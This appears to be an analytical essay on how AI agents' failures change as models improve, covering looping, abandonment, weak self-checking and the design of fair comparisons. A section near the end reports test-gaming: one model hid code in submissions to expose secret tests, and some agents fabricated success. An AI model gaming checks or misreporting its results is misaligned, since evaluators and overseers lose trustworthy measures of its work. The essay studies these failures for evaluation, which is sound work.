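Even a well-tested diagnosis applies to only one model, and developers often replace a model within months. Agents clearly repeat failed actions less often than they did in 2023. It is harder to tell whether they have overcome a weakness or whether it now appears mostly on tasks where no error message exposes it.

### From repeating to giving up

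Kwa and colleagues read a random sample of failed runs on METR's software tasks by two OpenAI models, GPT-4 1106 (a November 2023 version of GPT-4) and o1 (a later reasoning model). They put each run in a single category.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 1106 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Incorrect mental maths or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Premature abandonment of the task | 8 | 16 |
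| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 31 | 32 |

Repetition fell from 39% of failures to 6% for o1. If repetition made up the same share of both models' failures, samples of this size would differ this much in only about 1 in 400 comparisons. So the drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain because o1's true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%.

The rise in abandonment, from 8 runs to 16, is much weaker evidence. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The rise is also partly due to each run having only one label, so when one category shrinks, the others must take up a larger share. Among the runs not labelled as repetition, GPT-4 abandoned 8 of 19 (42%) and o1 abandoned 16 of 30 (53%), a gap that chance could easily produce. The changes in planning and reasoning are too small to interpret.

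"Premature abandonment" could also describe two kinds of run. One agent may stop because it has run out of ideas, while another may submit an answer because it wrongly believes it has finished. The first agent needs a reason to continue, and the second needs a better check of its work.

Kwa and colleagues point out that o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures were on harder ones. This selection effect could create a change in the table even if the models failed in the same ways on tasks of the same difficulty. Suppose any agent loops in half of its failures on short tasks and a tenth of those on long tasks. If an older model's 30 failures include 20 short tasks and 10 long ones, about 11 will contain loops. If a newer model passes all the short tasks, its 30 failures will all be on long ones, and only about 3 will contain loops.

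Selection may have the opposite effect on repetition, though. Gemini 3 looped far more on hard Wikipedia games than on easy ones, and OpenThinker3-1.5B looped more on hard mathematics problems. If METR's tasks are similar, harder tasks should have made o1 loop more, so the table may understate how much repetition declined. Selection is a more natural explanation for abandonment, since any agent is more likely to run out of ideas on a harder task.

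The table also reports abandonment as a share of failures rather than of attempts. A model that fails less often can therefore give up on fewer tasks overall, even if it gives up in a larger share of its failures. With these figures, o1 would have abandoned fewer tasks per attempt than GPT-4 only if its failure rate was less than about half of GPT-4's.

### Weaker and stronger models on the same work

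Testing several models on one benchmark avoids some of these problems, although the stronger models' failures still come from the harder tasks. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026), researchers used MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, to label 310 runs in which agents used alerts, logs and measurements to look for the cause of faults in computer systems. The team had developed MAST from more than 1,600 runs. It lists 14 types of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as repeating steps or failing to recognise when to stop; poor coordination between agents or with the environment, such as failing to ask for clarification; and poor checking of the result.

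| | Gemini 3 Flash | Kimi K2 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Average recall (share of the true causes found) | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Types of failure per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Runs that lost the conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

Stronger models had fewer things go wrong in each failed run. Sebin and colleagues describe Gemini's failures as isolated and those of gpt-oss-120b as cascades, in which a small error in reasoning leads to others. But Gemini's failed runs averaged 2.6 types of problem, so even they usually had more than one visible problem. The counts also can't show that one error caused the next, because a model with five separate weaknesses could produce the same labels.

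Some of those labels describe harmless behaviour. Step repetition appeared in more than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs, because an engineer investigating an outage often has to query the same measurement again to see whether a service has recovered. Gemini repeated steps less in its failed runs than in its successful ones, and Sebin and colleagues suggest that it sometimes failed because it did not repeat them enough.

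Incorrect verification, in which the agent wrongly concludes that its work is right, was 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues call it the strongest predictor of failure across all three models, but they also list it among the problems agents can recover from. Both can be true if a careless check does harm only when there is an error to catch. An agent with the right answer passes even if it checks its work badly, so comparing passes with failures may exaggerate how much worse the checking was in the failures.

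Kimi K2 often gave up just before reaching a solution, but it also kept going when it should have stopped. In about a quarter of its failed runs, it strayed from the task, typically because a tool returned a minor error and it began debugging its own scripts instead of the outage.

Sebin and colleagues recommend that Gemini's scaffold prevent a run from ending until a tool confirms the repair, and they expect little from better prompts. The figures they cite come from earlier experiments, not from reruns of these 310 cases, so Gemini's poor checking could still be a habit that a prompt would change.

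A model's size is a poor measure of its ability. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 runs from the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI), a benchmark of office tasks. The sample had 30 runs from each of three models on each of ten kinds of task, such as creating files, extracting lines of text and querying databases. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, did only slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter Granite 4 Small on some tasks that involved uncertainty. The small gap is less surprising given that Maverick uses only 17 billion of its parameters for any one token.

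The strongest of the three, DeepSeek V3.1, has the same architecture as DeepSeek V3 but a higher score, so size can't explain the improvement. Roig attributes it to reinforcement learning after the initial training. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate reinforcement learning from any other changes between the two versions. This result also fits with TIDE's loop ratios, which were usually but not always lower in the larger model of a family.

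Roig found four recurring patterns across the models:

- acting before checking the facts, such as guessing the layout of a database instead of inspecting it
- replacing something that is missing with a plausible alternative
- letting irrelevant data influence the answer
- breaking down under a heavy workload, with malformed tool calls, loops or poor recovery from errors

Only the last of these reliably leaves visible signs in a log, such as repeated commands or error messages. Suppose an agent has to report one customer's purchases, cannot find the name, and instead reports the purchases of a customer with a similar name. The query runs without an error and the result looks complete, so someone who searched only for those signs would miss the mistake.

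The test conditions may have contributed to some failures. Agents had 20 rounds and could call only one tool in each. One task asked for a tree of folders and files, which a single Python script could create. An agent that created them one at a time could run out of rounds after a few early mistakes. All three models also ran without extended reasoning, so the patterns may differ in models that use it.

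### Tasks without a clear signal of failure

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents struggled when a task had no clear feedback or when they had to look for information themselves. They scored tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the environment changed during the work. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but their performance improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks.

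By late 2026, agents could complete far longer tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The leading horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. On coding and optimisation, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

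The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

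A day's work would be hard to complete without recovering from many errors. An agent that kept retrying each failed command until its budget ran out could not do it, so time horizons this long are strong indirect evidence that leading agents now handle explicit errors well.

METR also set tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No test returns an error when a proposed evaluation is dull or measures the wrong thing, so the agent has to find the fault itself.

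Models have also improved at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Researchers still found none of the designs useful, so the bar is presumably lower than the standard they would want for their own work.

METR (2026) saw similar weaknesses in June when it gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. An agent that pursues the wrong measure can do every later step correctly, so its log may look like a competent run.

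In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings.

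GPT-4 often repeated an action after receiving a message that it had failed. Relying on a first attempt is almost the opposite failure. An agent that writes a mediocre research plan gets no error message and moves on. Neither agent improves on what it has done, but only GPT-4 repeats actions in a way that software can count.

A reminder to revise the plan might help if the agent would recognise a better one. But Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, and a second draft is little use if the agent can't tell which draft is better. That makes poor judgement a more plausible explanation than a habit of stopping early, though it would be worth testing whether models still prefer their own output when the grading criteria are clear and authorship is hidden.

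*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a diagnostic mistake from an earlier round of Epoch's tests. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It mistook these spurious failures for a limit on the models' capabilities and presented them as a key finding, and nothing in the experiment indicated the error.

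In the same tests, agents did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required them to infer a standard from examples. For instance, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after seeing many of Epoch's graphics. Yet it had become so reliable at making basic charts that Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the tests and began to automate it. Dropping such tasks skews the remaining set toward those that models still fail.

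Work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the more easily checked tasks in METR's original set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios compare different tasks, and METR did not measure the longer horizons itself. Some of the shortfall may also come from requests that leave out context a colleague would know, rather than from the agent.

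### Failures that pass the test

An agent can also avoid a visible failure by cheating. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

If an agent can't complete a task and copies the answer, a grader that misses the copying records a success. Suppose an agent fails 10 of 100 runs and passes another 30 by cheating. A reviewer who reads only the 10 failures may find no loops and conclude that the agent rarely gets stuck, but it may have cheated in the other 30 because it was stuck. Fabricated results can also obscure that an agent was stuck, even when the test has no flaw, as with the command-line agents from 2025 that fabricated success after a run was already lost.

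But cheating doesn't prove that an agent can't do the task, since the shortcut may have been quicker. An evaluator can check by closing the shortcut and rerunning the task. If the agent then solves it, the agent cheated out of habit, not inability. If it loops, gives up or submits something wrong, it passed earlier only because of the shortcut.

METR believes a scaffold's prompts can influence how much an agent cheats, so a high rate may not reflect the model alone. A measured rate also includes only detected cheating, which could be a smaller share of the total for agents skilled enough to disguise it.

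### Has the limit gone, or has it become harder to see?

When the installation of version 3 fails, a 2023 agent might run the same command five times. A more capable agent reads the error message, installs version 2 and finishes the analysis. If version 2 calculates one of the statistics differently, the report now contains a wrong figure, and no error message points to it. The newer agent has solved the installation problem but run into a second problem that the older agent never got far enough to encounter.

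An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving agents the same fault with and without an error message. The success rates below are invented.

| | Fault with an error message | Same fault without a message |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 20% |
| Newer model, if it has become better at finding faults in general | 90% | 85% |
| Newer model, if it has only become better at using messages | 90% | 25% |

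A count of loops in the first column would fall in either case, so it could not tell the last two rows apart.

The evidence so far suggests a result between them. METR's tests of evaluation design and its comparison of messier tasks both indicate that agents have improved at work with little feedback. But agents still miss many of their own errors, and feedback does not always fix this. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, more than half of the missed mistakes remained after the agents were told that the work had failed.

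Training may explain why performance on the two kinds of task has diverged. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Developers can easily reward a model for correct answers in these fields, and the model can learn during training to try something else after an error. Rewarding a good choice of research question is much harder, because people may disagree about whether the choice was good or take months to find out.

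Older agents were probably at least as bad at judging their own work, but they often failed before it mattered, so it would be misleading to say that the limit has moved. The decline in loops is good evidence that agents make better use of explicit errors, but weak evidence that they notice errors that the environment doesn't report.

### What a comparison on identical tasks would need

Evaluators would have to run old and new models on the same versions of the same tasks to show that failures have changed with capability. This is difficult. When METR revised its tasks and changed its testing software for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some of the oldest would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

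The revision shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Although the models had not changed, the estimated horizon for GPT-4 1106, the older model in the failure table, fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Most of the difference came from the tasks and from chance, but the scaffold had some effect. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old software than in the new. A comparison of failures should therefore test each model in more than one scaffold, because otherwise a habit that one scaffold encourages may look like a difference between generations of models.

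Faulty tasks make up a larger share of failures as agents improve. If 5 of 100 tasks are impossible, they account for 10% of the failures of an agent that fails 50 tasks, but 50% of the failures of an agent that fails 10. An evaluator who didn't check the tasks could conclude that the stronger agent had developed a new and persistent kind of failure.

The most direct way to compare an older and a newer model is to run both several times on tasks that each sometimes fails. This holds difficulty fixed but leaves out the easy tasks that only the older model fails, so the results apply to the harder tasks. Evaluators should report results on those easy tasks separately. They should also report how often each failure pattern occurs per attempt, not just per failure, and look for the same patterns in successful runs to identify harmless repetition and catch cheating.

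Annotators should label both models' runs using the same definitions. They should give a run more than one label where it fits, so that a fall in loops does not automatically raise the share of every other category. Ideally, they would not know which model produced a run, although they may recognise the model by its style.

The samples also have to be much larger than METR's. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in abandonment from 25% to 50% of failures, an evaluator would need about 58 failures from each model. Detecting a rise from 25% to 35% would take about 330 from each. These figures assume independent failures, and ten failures on one task provide less evidence than ten on different tasks.

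Evaluators can run openly released models years later if they have kept the old tasks and scaffolds. Once a company withdraws a closed model, evaluators have only its saved trajectories. They can relabel those under new definitions, but they can't change a condition and rerun the model to find out why it failed.
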